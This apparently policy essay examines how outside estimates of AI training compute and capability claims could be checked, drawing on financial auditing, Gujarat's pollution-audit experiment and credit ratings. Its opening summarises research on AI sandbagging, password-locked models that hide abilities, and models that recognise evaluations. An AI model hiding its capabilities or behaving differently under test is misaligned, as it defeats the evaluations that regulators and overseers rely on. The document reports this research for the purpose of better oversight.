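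Experiments have shown that models can hide abilities during testing. In *AI Sandbagging*, van der Weij and colleagues (2024) instructed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge. The models' scores fell on those tests but held up on general ones. The researchers also trained models to hide particular abilities unless the prompt contained a password, which an outsider with ordinary access would be unlikely to guess.

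Evaluators with access to the weights are more likely to find a hidden ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt and colleagues locked models in a similar way and then trained them further on examples of good answers. A few high-quality examples were often enough to restore the hidden ability. If a model still performs poorly after this kind of training, that is considerably stronger evidence that it lacks the ability, though it might still resist the training in a way that deliberately locked models don't.

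A model might also change its behaviour without any instruction from its developer if it recognises that it is being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models records of tests and of real use and asked which were which. Given one record of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test record as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily underperform in it, and these models date from 2025. But newer models are unlikely to be worse at recognising tests, so a methodology should include some tasks that look like ordinary use and compare the results with those from the other tasks.

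### Forecasts made before training ends

Developers often have to notify regulators before the model exists, so they may only be able to submit a forecast. They usually make one by training small models, measuring how scores rise with compute, and extrapolating to the full training run.

Results from smaller models can sometimes predict a larger model's capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes predicting GPT-4's success rate on part of HumanEval from models that used at most a thousandth of the compute, and the prediction was close. The same report describes a task on which performance had fallen steadily as models got larger, until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Hobbhahn and colleagues write that predicting capabilities from scaling laws remains elusive, even though their own method depends on a broad relationship between scale and capabilities.

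An outsider without the developer's small models can forecast capability much less accurately. Ho and colleagues' estimates of k, the rate at which capability rises with the logarithm of compute, run from about 0.12 to 0.20. Going from a trial run of 10^23 FLOP to a full run of 1.2×10^25 multiplies compute by 120, which adds between 0.6 and 1.0 units of capability. That range is almost 0.4 units wide, about twice the spread of the ten best models in their study. An outsider can use such a forecast to show that a model will be far behind the leaders, but not to rank a model that might end up among them.

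Forecasts also tend to leave out gains made after pre-training. Reinforcement learning, better tools and more computation per answer can all raise scores, and the developer may not have decided on them when it files. Forecasts that omit these gains nearly always underestimate the finished model. The comparison with other models is also awkward, because the Commission asks whether a model is among the most advanced at the time of notification. Read literally, this test compares a model due in six months with today's leading models, which makes it harder for the developer to argue that its model will be behind.

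The duty to notify again makes an unfinished model easier to handle. A developer could submit a forecast that names the benchmarks, test settings, expected score range and planned work after pre-training, and an evaluator could run the same tests on the finished model. If the scores exceeded the forecast range, the facts behind an acceptance would have changed, and the Commission could reverse the acceptance.

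## How an outside estimate differs from an audit of financial statements

In company accounts, an auditor gives an opinion on figures that someone else prepared, so the person who supplies a figure can't also audit it. An AI developer may want to use the word "audit" more broadly, for the signed report it usually gets when it pays an outsider to estimate a model's training compute or test its capabilities.

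### Who prepares the figure and who audits it

A company's managers prepare its financial statements under published accounting rules, such as the International Financial Reporting Standards. They sign the statements and are responsible for any errors. An outside auditor then gathers evidence and gives an opinion on whether the statements present the company's finances fairly in all material respects. An error is material if it could change a reader's decision.

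The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US listed companies, says in its *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) that an auditor must obtain "reasonable assurance" that the statements contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. Reasonable assurance is a high level of confidence but not certainty, so statements that receive a clean opinion can still contain a material misstatement.

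An outsider who estimates training compute prepares a figure, as managers prepare financial statements. Suppose the firm in Lyon hires an estimator, who puts its base model at 3×10^24 FLOP, and the firm relies on that figure to show that it has no new duties. Nobody has audited the figure. The estimator's independence from the original developer gives it less reason to bias the figure, but it can still make arithmetic errors. An audit would require a second person to check where the estimator found the number of training tokens and whether a different reading of the same evidence would put the firm over the threshold.

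Managers who prepare a company's accounts usually have the invoices and bank statements behind the figures, and their auditor can demand to see these records. In the Lyon case, the original developer has the records but takes no part in the filing. An auditor could confirm that the estimator reasoned well from public facts, but probably couldn't confirm that those facts were right.

### The self-review problem

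People are bad at finding their own mistakes, partly because they repeat the assumptions that caused them. An estimator who assumed 40% utilisation once will probably find it reasonable again. Admitting the mistake would also mean telling a client that the work it paid for was wrong. The term for this in accountants' ethics codes is the self-review threat.

In 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, more for other services than for the audit. Section 201 of the Act bans the auditor of a listed company from keeping the company's books, valuing its assets or doing its actuarial work, among other services. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, permits those three only if it is reasonable to conclude that the results won't be checked in the audit. The EU has a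 similar ban for the auditors of listed companies, banks and insurers, although member states may allow some valuation work that has no material effect on the accounts.

Adding up a developer's chip logs to get a compute figure is similar to bookkeeping, and inferring the figure from indirect evidence is similar to valuation. A rule modelled on section 201 would bar a firm that did either from auditing the figure. It would probably also bar a firm that had built the developer's system for logging compute, because section 201 covers the design of financial information systems. The existing bans apply to auditors of financial statements, so a regulator that wanted the same separation for compute figures would have to require it.

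Auditors calculate their own numbers to check whether a client's figure is plausible, but they keep those numbers in their working papers, and the client's figure remains in the accounts. Clients also accept corrections that an auditor proposes. But if a client has no figure, the auditor has nothing to correct, and if the client files the auditor's number, the auditor can no longer give an independent opinion on it.

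### Closer counterparts in finance

Accountants and other financial experts sign several kinds of report that aren't audits of financial statements, and most outside estimates resemble one of them. The standards in the table, whose names begin with ISRS or ISAE, come from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB).

| Report | What the signature certifies | Equivalent for an AI model |
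|---|---|---|
| Expert valuation | An opinion of what something was worth on a stated date, under stated assumptions | An estimate of an undisclosed model's training compute |
| Actuarial report | An estimate of uncertain future payments, using the profession's methods | An estimate made under a shared methodology |
| Compilation (ISRS 4410) | That the accountant helped to put the client's information into the required form, with no assurance that it is right | Putting the developer's own parameter and token counts into the formula |
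| Agreed-upon procedures (ISRS 4400) | The factual results of specified checks, with no opinion | Comparing reported chip-hours with the cloud company's bills |
| Limited assurance (ISAE 3000) | That the work brought nothing to light suggesting a material error | A short review of the figure and the method |
| Reasonable assurance (ISAE 3000) | That the figure is right in all material respects | A full check of logs, bills and excluded work |

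The estimator in Lyon is most like a valuer. A company that owns an office building may hire a valuer, put the valuation in its accounts and then have an auditor test it. The auditor still has to test the valuation even if the valuer is expert, honest and independent.

An insurer has to set money aside today for claims it may pay over decades, and nobody can know the total in advance. An actuary estimates the total with methods that other actuaries use, states the assumptions, and later compares the estimate with what the insurer paid. Compute estimators have some shared methods but have hardly begun to compare their estimates with the compute that developers actually used.

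In a compilation, the accountant may calculate correctly from wrong token counts. Readers can easily mistake the compilation for a check because a professional's name appears on it. An accountant who follows ISRS 4410 therefore has to state in the report that the engagement provides no assurance.

Agreed-upon procedures may be the most useful of these for a regulator with a narrow question. An accountant could report that a developer claimed 3.0 million chip-hours and that its two cloud companies billed it for 3.4 million. The accountant would give no opinion on the model's total compute, but the European Commission would know to ask about the other 400,000 hours.

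Limited and reasonable assurance differ in how much work the accountant does and how they word the conclusion. With limited assurance, the accountant might write that they found nothing to suggest the model's compute exceeded 10^25 FLOP. With reasonable assurance, they might write that the compute was 8×10^24 FLOP in all material respects. The less the accountant examines, the easier the first statement is to make, so the two are not equivalent, though a hurried reader could take them to be.

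ISAE 3000 complicates the separation of roles because it allows a "direct engagement", in which the accountant both measures the subject and gives assurance on the result. An evaluator that tested a model could in principle issue an assurance report even if the developer had made no claim about the model's capabilities. The evaluator's own quality controls would then be the main protection against mistakes, so a regulator should still ask whether anyone outside the evaluator has repeated the work.

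Before giving any assurance under ISAE 3000, the accountant also needs suitable criteria for judging the subject. These must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The Commission's rules for counting compute nearly qualify, but they are incomplete on reinforcement learning and shared ancestor models. "Matching the most advanced models" is far too vague to qualify until someone chooses the reference models, the tests and the permitted gap, so a careful accountant would settle those first or decline the job.

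### How auditors test someone else's estimate

Company accounts contain many figures that have to be estimated, such as how much of the money customers owe will never be paid. The PCAOB's *AS 2501*, the US standard for auditing these estimates, describes them as generally involving subjective assumptions and measurement uncertainty. Under both AS 2501 and its international equivalent, ISA 540, auditors use one or more of three approaches: testing the company's process, developing an independent estimate, and examining later events.

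To test the process, the auditor retraces the company's steps and checks whether the method fits the rules, the data are complete and the main assumptions are reasonable. For a compute figure, the auditor recalculates the chip-hours from the logs, looks for compute spent on discarded synthetic data that belongs in the total, and compares the assumed utilisation with speeds recorded during training. The utilisation check deserves the most time, because changing the assumption from 30% to 50% raises the total by two-thirds. For a capability claim, the auditor confirms the model version, reads a sample of answers and repeats some of the tests. In Hobbhahn and colleagues' trial, reading DeepSeek-R1's failed answers would have shown that the model was running out of space.

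An auditor who develops an independent estimate chooses some or all of the assumptions and compares the result with the company's. Suppose a developer reports 9×10^24 FLOP and the auditor finds that cloud bills support any figure from 9.5×10^24 to 1.3×10^25. Under the PCAOB's rules for financial audits, the misstatement is the difference between the reported figure and the nearest end of the supported range, which here is 5×10^23, or about 5% of the corrected figure. The developer could correct its figure to 9.5×10^24 and remain under the EU's 10^25 threshold, although most of the auditor's range is above it.

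The nearest-end rule is fair to managers who have to put a single number in the accounts. Applied to a legal threshold, it would resolve all the uncertainty in the developer's favor. A regulator using this approach needs a separate rule for ranges that cross the threshold.

If the auditor knows only that utilisation was between 20% and 60%, the top of the estimated range is three times the bottom, and almost any figure the developer reports will fall inside it. Under ISA 540, an auditor may include only amounts that the evidence supports, so being unable to rule out an amount is not enough reason to include it. The auditor has to look for better evidence. If none exists, the fact that the developer's figure falls inside the range is only weak evidence that it is correct.

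For capabilities, the independent estimate would be a second set of tests of the same abilities, preferably with questions the developer has never seen. The two sets of results agree if the model holds the same position relative to the reference models in both, even if its percentage scores differ.

Later events show whether many accounting estimates were right. If a customer pays in February, the company was right in December to expect the money. Some compute estimates can be checked the same way, against the cloud company's final bill or, if the developer forecast a run's total, against the complete logs from that run. An auditor who follows ISA 540 also reviews how earlier estimates turned out. If a developer forecast 8×10^24 FLOP for each of its last three models and finished each at 1.1×10^25, the auditor has good reason to doubt a fourth forecast of 8×10^24. An outside estimate of a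 secretive company's model may never be checked this way, because the company may never publish the figure.

Events after release can also reveal what a model could do when it was tested, but the auditor has to check what has changed since the test. Under international accounting rules, a company adjusts its figures for a later event only if the event shows conditions that already existed at the end of the year. The same distinction works well for capabilities. If users find a better way to instruct an unchanged model, the model already had the ability on the day of the test and the original claim was wrong. But if the developer has trained the model further, the claim may have been right when it was made.

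### What inspectors find

Auditors still find estimates hard, despite long practice. The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators collects inspection results from regulators around the world on the six largest audit networks. In its *Survey of Inspection Findings 2025* (2026), inspectors found at least one significant deficiency in 112 of the 498 audits in which they examined auditors' work on estimates, or 22%, up from 16% a year earlier. That was the highest rate among the 17 areas covered, followed by tests of companies' internal controls at 14%.

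Of the 166 findings on estimates, 95 concerned auditors who had not properly assessed whether the assumptions were reasonable, including in light of contrary evidence. CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB’s Latest ‘Audit Focus’ Explores Challenges of Auditing Accounting Estimates* (2025) reports that PCAOB inspectors also keep finding auditors who failed to identify which assumptions were significant. An auditor of a compute figure could make the same mistake by checking every chip-hour but accepting the assumed utilisation without question.

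The PCAOB suggests that these failures may occur partly because auditors anchor on management's figure and give too much weight to evidence that supports it. A reviewer of a compute figure could reduce this problem by making an independent estimate before seeing the developer's. The IAASB revised ISA 540 to make auditors consider sources of risk beyond the uncertainty of the estimate. IAASB's *Post-Implementation Review of ISA 540 (Revised)* (2026) lists recurring criticism from inspectors among the reasons for the revision.

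In 2024, PCAOB inspectors concluded that auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinion in 39% of the audits they reviewed, down from 46% in 2023. These rates cover whole audits, not just estimates, though the PCAOB says that failures to test estimates properly cause deficiencies in many parts of the accounts. The PCAOB chooses many audits because they look risky, so the rates overstate the problem across all audits. It expected the 2024 rate to be about 19% among audits it selected at random from the firms it inspects every year.

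At the four largest US firms, the share of audits with serious deficiencies fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. At Ernst & Young, inspectors found such deficiencies in 18 of 64 audits in 2024 and 3 of 64 in 2025. The remaining problems included the testing of insurance reserves, a typical accounting estimate, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*.

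*Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, questions whether the improvement is real. It calculates that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14% to 17% in 2025, and puts the odds of the overall drop occurring by chance at 1 in 14,000. The post raises the possibility that the PCAOB has grown lax, since the SEC had replaced nearly all of its board and cut its budget, but acknowledges that this is speculation about a confidential process. The published rates can't show whether the drop came from better audits, gentler inspections or both.

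A company's accounts can be correct even if the audit was deficient. *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, from the Center for Audit Quality, the audit industry's own association, says that only one of the 312 audits the PCAOB reviewed in 2025 led a company to restate its accounts. That is encouraging, but a company restates only when someone finds the error, and an auditor without enough evidence is less likely to find it.

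These failures occurred even though auditors are trained, have legal access to the client's records, and have their work inspected by a regulator. Most compute estimators have none of these advantages, so there is no reason to expect them to fail less often.

### Where compute resembles money, and where capabilities do not

| Feature | Company accounts | Training compute | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
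| Records | Double entry: each transaction appears in two places, and the totals must balance | Chip logs and bills, with no built-in second entry | Test scores and answers, with nothing to balance |
| Outside confirmation | Banks, customers and suppliers | The cloud company, if the developer rents | Another evaluator can repeat the test |
| Definitions | Detailed standards with a long history of interpretation | The Commission's counting rules, with gaps | No official list of tests or reference models |
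| Materiality | Would the error change an investor's decision? | Would it move the figure across a threshold? | Would it change the comparison with the leading models? |
| Reporting period | Usually a year with a fixed end | From the start of the large pre-training run, with no fixed end | The day of the test |
| Correction by later events | Payments and sales settle many estimates | Final logs or a later disclosure, if there is one | New uses can prove that an ability exists, but not that it doesn't |

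Compute is recorded most like money when a developer rents its chips. The cloud company meters and bills the chip-hours, and the payment appears as a cost in the developer's accounts and as revenue in the cloud company's. At €2 a chip-hour and the computing rate in the Commission's H100 example, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would cost more than €11 million, so hiding it would mean hiding a large payment in both companies' accounts.

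A developer gets no hourly bill for chips it owns, but their recorded uses should still add up to the hours available, much as cash records have to balance. For example, a hypothetical cluster of 4,000 chips has 8.64 million chip-hours available over 90 days. If the developer attributes 4 million to training a new model, 2 million to serving customers, and 600,000 to repairs and idle time, about 2 million are unexplained. At the Commission's rate, the declared training used 7×10^24 FLOP, and the unexplained hours could have supplied another 3.6×10^24. The model's total would exceed 10^25 FLOP if all of those hours went into training it.

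An outside estimate of training compute is less like a financial audit when the purpose of the work matters. An accountant can record chip rental as a cost without knowing much about what the chip was used for. But whether the work counts as training compute can depend on what the developer later did with the output, which a bill doesn't show.

A company's accounts also begin with an opening balance, which last year's auditor has usually examined. For a modified model, the equivalent is the original model's training compute, which may be an outsider's estimate with a wide range. The firm in Lyon could have all its fine-tuning compute audited, and its total would still depend on an unaudited figure for the original model that is several times larger.

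Auditors often start from a rule of thumb for materiality, such as 5% of pre-tax profit, but a fixed percentage makes little sense for compute estimates, because the size of error that matters depends on how close the estimate is to a regulatory threshold. An estimate of 4×10^25 FLOP that is 20% too high leaves the model in the same EU class, while an estimate of 9.9×10^24 that is 2% too low may put a model in the lower class when it belongs in the higher one. The same problem arises in accounting when a loan agreement requires a borrower to keep its debts below some limit. Under SEC staff guidance from 1999, even a small error can be material if it hides a breach of such an agreement or of a regulatory requirement.

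An auditor also has to know whether the client would benefit from overstating or understating a figure. Financial auditors worry mostly about overstated assets and understated debts. Similarly, a developer has a reason to understate its own compute, while a modifier usually has a reason to overstate the compute used to train the original model. An auditor therefore has to check the first figure mainly for understatement and the second mainly for overstatement.

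An auditor can't check a model's capabilities against a meter reading, a seller's records or a total that the parts must add up to. The closest equivalent in financial statements is what US accountants call a Level 3 asset, such as a stake in a private company, whose value depends on inputs that nobody can observe in a market. PCAOB staff describe these as the hardest assets to value, but the owner may eventually sell the stake and learn its price. A capability claim is more like a product-testing laboratory's certificate, which covers a particular item under stated conditions. An auditor can properly check that a model scored 62% on a named test with named tools. The claim that the model lacks high-impact capabilities is much broader, and I doubt that any amount of bookkeeping would make it auditable in the same way.

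### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for an audit system for AI companies. It focuses on models whose weights are not public and that are within about a year of the leading models. Auditors would use confidential information to verify developers' claims about safety and security, and to evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards. "Audit" is broader here than in finance because it includes producing new measurements as well as checking claims.

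They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much an auditor has verified and how much it has taken on trust.

| Level | Length and rough cost | Access | What the auditor could conclude | What could escape | Readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system through an online connection, and a few internal documents | A short evaluation found no evidence of a particular dangerous ability | Undisclosed training, deliberate concealment, abilities that are hard to draw out | Achievable |
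| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the inner workings, samples of logs, compute records, staff interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules | Undisclosed training, problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud | Expected by mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, detailed compute accounts | The company had no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring, collusion, compromised hardware | Not feasible; possibly early 2027 |
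| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | The company complied, even allowing for determined attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Not feasible; possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues call the cost figures very uncertain, and the dates for the upper levels depend on large investments starting soon. They propose AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and want the leading companies to move up to AAL-2 soon.

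These levels give the least assurance about training compute, the number needed to apply the compute laws. At the lower levels, an auditor will probably have to take claims about compute use on trust, because accounting for all of a company's compute is technically difficult. An AAL-2 auditor would see compute records and samples of logs, and could catch a wrong utilisation figure or an arithmetic error, but couldn't rule out that the developer had omitted a training run.

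Financial auditors distinguish between checking that recorded items are correct and checking that the record is complete. Completeness is usually harder to check because a missing item leaves no entry to start from. Enron, for example, kept much of its debt off its balance sheet. A developer's claim to be below 10^25 FLOP is mainly a claim that its record of compute is complete. In this scheme, only an AAL-3 auditor could support that claim with much confidence if the developer were hiding something, and AAL-3 does not exist yet. A regulator can still accept the claim today, but it should recognize that it is trusting the developer not to have concealed anything.

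The term "limited assurance" could confuse readers who know finance, because it refers to both AAL-1 and the lower kind of engagement under ISAE 3000, which involve different work. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AAL-1 falls short of what some other fields would call an audit.

They also want AI auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason, and cite the international and US standards on modified audit opinions as precedents. Financial auditors are usually a little milder. If they can't get enough evidence, they qualify their opinion or decline to give one, and they say the accounts are wrong only when they have evidence of it. The effect for a regulator may be similar, since a developer with no opinion on its figure has not shown that it is under the threshold. But the audit report should make clear whether the auditor found the figure to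 be false or could not tell.

None of the four levels suits the firm in Lyon. Even the cheapest would cost several hundred thousand dollars, and the relevant records belong to another company. It needs something more like a valuation, with a second valuer to check the result if it is close to the threshold.

### Does the comparison with finance mislead?

One objection to calling these reports audits is that the word gives them unearned credibility. People trust audited accounts because auditors follow detailed rules and have legal access to records, and a regulator can inspect their work. A capability report has few of these safeguards, yet a customer or a minister may trust it just as much. The objection also applies to financial audits, since Enron's accounts had a clean audit opinion.

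Following the model of financial audits may also encourage people to check what is easy to count. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about the part examined and wrong about the company. For example, an auditor might confirm the training compute of a developer's best-known model to two significant figures while the company ran a riskier model internally. The figure would be correct but would mislead readers about how safe the company was.

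I find the objection convincing about the word "audit" but much less convincing about separating the person who prepares a figure from the person who checks it. That separation doesn't require the figure to be exact. Auditors already give opinions on accounts that contain estimates, such as insurance reserves and stakes in private companies. These figures most need a second person to check them, because the preparer has the most room to choose a convenient assumption. The failure rate on estimates doesn't show that checking is pointless either. Inspectors know about the failures because they went back to the working papers, which an estimator can keep as easily as an accountant can.

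The auditor's short standard opinion is harder to adapt to outside estimates. A financial auditor can summarize months of work in one sentence because readers share a large body of rules about what that sentence means. Few such rules exist for training compute, and almost none for capabilities. An outside estimator therefore has to include in the report what an auditor could leave to the standards: the range, the counting rules, the sources of each input and the checks that nobody made. The report on the base model in Lyon should be titled "estimate", name the estimator as the person who prepared the figure, and state that nobody has compared the figure with the original developer's records.

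## Choosing, paying and supervising the estimator

Suppose the firm in Lyon asks five honest estimators for the training compute of its base model and files the highest answer. The true figure is 10^24 FLOP. If the estimators' errors are independent and typically a factor of two either way, the highest estimate will average about 2.2×10^24. That raises the firm's threshold from 3.3×10^23 to about 7.5×10^23, so the filing wrongly puts the firm's own 4×10^23 FLOP well below the threshold.

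Requiring the firm to register each estimator before work starts, and to file every figure it receives, would probably prevent this, whereas a ban on bribes wouldn't. The rules about the estimator can therefore matter as much as the estimator's formula.

### Who may act

The loosest rule lets anyone sign an estimate. This can be reasonable for compute, because a competent graduate student can multiply a published parameter count by a published token count, and a reviewer can repeat the calculation. It works badly when the answer depends on judgement, such as a guess at hardware utilisation or a decision about how much effort to put into eliciting a model's capabilities in a test.

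At the other extreme, only the regulator's own staff would produce estimates. They have no client to please, but they would be judging a developer against their own figure, which is the self-review problem again. The regulator would also need enough staff to do the work.

California has chosen accreditation, which falls between the two. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 in 2026, and CIO Dive reports that it creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) analyses an earlier version, under which auditors would enrol through the state's Government Operations Agency and AI audits carried out under state statutes would have to meet minimum standards. The March 2026 version also barred conflicts of interest and unauthorised disclosure, according to AGORA's *California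 AB 1405 (AI auditors)*.

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill as premature. Its witness argued that AI auditing lacks objective standards for judging auditors, so a registry would encourage uneven work and create distrust, according to Citizen Portal's summary of the hearing. She had a point about competence, since the state can't test whether someone estimates compute well until it has decided what a good estimate looks like. But the state can already check whether an auditor owns shares in its client, and strike off auditors who lie about it, without a technical standard.

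A single category of "AI auditor" would also be too broad. Estimating compute requires knowledge of chips and training methods, whereas testing capabilities requires good test tasks, a computing budget and access to the model. Brundage and colleagues propose tiered certificates with endorsements for specialities, and suggest that organisations form consortia or subcontract when no single one has all the skills needed.

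Few bodies are qualified to be accredited, and the Commission has conceded that their methods may be inconsistent at first. Many people who understand large training runs learned about them by working for a developer, so a strict ban on past ties to developers would further shrink the small pool of candidates. Brundage and colleagues prefer mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and cooling-off periods for people moving to or from a developer.

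Evaluators also have financial ties to the companies they evaluate. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems built by Epoch AI, and had access to most of the questions and answers. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only after launching the benchmark, and later acknowledged that it should have been more open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems. METR has said that it doesn't take payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Even an unpaid evaluator may hesitate to publish harsh findings if the developer can withdraw access to its models.

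### Who chooses, and who pays

If the developer chooses and pays the estimator, the arrangement is quick to set up and needs no new institution. The developer can pick someone who understands its systems and whom it trusts with confidential information. But it can also pick someone lenient, or replace an estimator whose earlier estimate it disliked.

A regulator can make it harder for a developer to pick a lenient estimator without taking over the choice. It could require the developer to choose from an approved list, or offer three names and let the developer reject one. It could also assign the estimator outright. Estimators would then gain nothing from a reputation for leniency, but the one assigned may have no experience with systems like the developer's.

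Whoever pays for an estimate need not choose the estimator. Developers could pay into a common fund, from which the regulator pays every estimator a fixed fee. Taxpayers could pay instead, or those who rely on the estimate could, such as insurers and large customers. The developer fund seems fairest, since developers create the need for the work. Insurers and customers would find it harder to split the bill, because each would rather read an estimate that someone else paid for.

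None of this helps much if the fee is too low, because an estimator paid for half a day's work on a job that takes a week will either lose money or guess.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on these choices comes from a study of industrial pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed how auditors were selected and paid for some plants, kept the old system for others, and then measured the pollution themselves.

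Since 1996 Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year and sent their readings to the state regulator. On paper the safeguards were strong. Each audit team needed four members with specified degrees, had to renew its certification every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports.

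The plants still chose and paid their auditors, and hardly anyone checked the work. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, while an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings they reported.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities, in 2009 and 2010. Duflo and colleagues put 233 of them at random into a new system with four parts:

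- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

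The other 240 plants kept the old system. Near the end, the researchers had the same colleges back-check a sample of these plants too, so they could compare the auditors' reports in both groups with independent measurements.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. False reporting was especially blatant for suspended particles, a form of air pollution. Auditors reported 93% of plants as compliant and put 73% of them in a narrow band just below the limit, while the back-checks found 59% over it.

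The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but didn't eliminate them. For suspended particles, auditors still put 39% of plants under the new system in the narrow band, while back-checks found only 14% there. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution under the new one, so better firms joining doesn't fully explain the improvement. That comparison is less certain when it uses the smaller set of back-checked readings.

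Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their emissions were on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14, though Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine.

The share of readings within the limit rose by 2.7 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. The plants that cleaned up were the worst polluters, because only they expected a heavy penalty if their pollution was reported accurately. The regulator ordered or threatened a shutdown in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

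The researchers introduced the four parts together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Two findings hint that the accuracy payments and the back-checks each helped. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy payments began, and firms that had recently been through a back-check also became more accurate at plants under the old system. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another, because higher pay doesn't reward accuracy unless someone checks the work, and checks are a weak deterrent if firms can still win clients by being lenient.

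They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They also warn that two years is a short test, since the back-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors.

### What carries over to AI

The central pool is the easiest part to apply to AI. Illinois already charges large AI developers a share of the cost of administering its new law, so it has a way to collect the money. The flat fee would have to vary with the job, because testing a leading model and reading a technical paper cost very different amounts.

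Random assignment is harder to apply to AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second, all doing much the same work with the same equipment. AI has far fewer evaluators, and each needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know a client is expensive. A regulator could, for example, assign an evaluator for three years and then choose another. The developer would be unable to dismiss the evaluator, and a new evaluator would not have to learn the developer's systems every year.

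Back-checks work well for some AI figures and not at all for others. If a developer kept its chip logs, a second estimator can add them up again, and if it kept an exact copy of the model, a second evaluator can repeat the tests. Neither check is possible for the Lyon firm's base model, because nobody outside the original developer can measure what happened. Another estimator can only read the same public facts.

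The way round this is to plant cases with known answers. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which an employer secretly changes something at random and sees whether the monitor reports the change. A regulator could similarly mix models whose compute it already knows into an estimator's workload, after removing the documents that reveal the figure. It would have to avoid famous models, because any competent estimator would recognise them. The Commission receives compute figures when developers notify it of systemic-risk models, but it would have to find a way to use them without breaching confidentiality.

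Paying estimators for accuracy requires the same known answers and a better formula than Gujarat's. That formula seems to have averaged the signed differences between the auditor's readings and the back-checks, so a reading that was too high could cancel one that was too low. On a similar measure, an estimator who put one model's compute at twice the true figure and the next model's at half would look perfect. The score should count each as an error of a factor of two.

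The finding about compliance is the most worrying one for AI law, because a compute threshold matters most to developers just above or below it, and the Gujarat plants slightly over the limit hardly changed their behaviour. Their auditors did start reporting more honestly, including about these plants, and honest reporting is most of what a regulator wants from an estimator. But developers would take small excesses seriously only if the Commission acted on them.

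About three in ten plants in each group filed no audit report, and the new system had no clear effect on that share. Changing how estimators are chosen won't make a developer file if it decides the law doesn't apply to it.

### Issuers that pay for their own credit ratings

A company or bank that sells debt usually pays a rating agency to grade it. These agencies are better known and have fewer competitors than Gujarat's auditors, so they have more to lose from a bad reputation. The evidence suggests that this wasn't enough to keep their ratings accurate.

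Duflo and colleagues cite two 2011 studies of credit ratings. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans divided into slices of different risk. The agency's surveillance team made more accurate judgements than the team closer to the business side, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

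These studies are weaker evidence than the experiment, because nobody assigned the agencies to issuers at random, and two agencies may disagree for honest reasons. In one respect, though, they cover a market more like AI's, where a handful of respected evaluators will know their large clients well and hope to keep them for years.

In 2008 the agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to take payment upfront. This reduces the pressure to please the client, because an agency that already has its fee risks only future work by disappointing them. Upfront payment and a duty to file every estimate would together remove most of the benefit to the firm in Lyon of asking five people.

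### What the present rules cover

None of the main rules on outside evaluators was written to produce a compute estimate for a developer that lacks one, and most don't mention compute.

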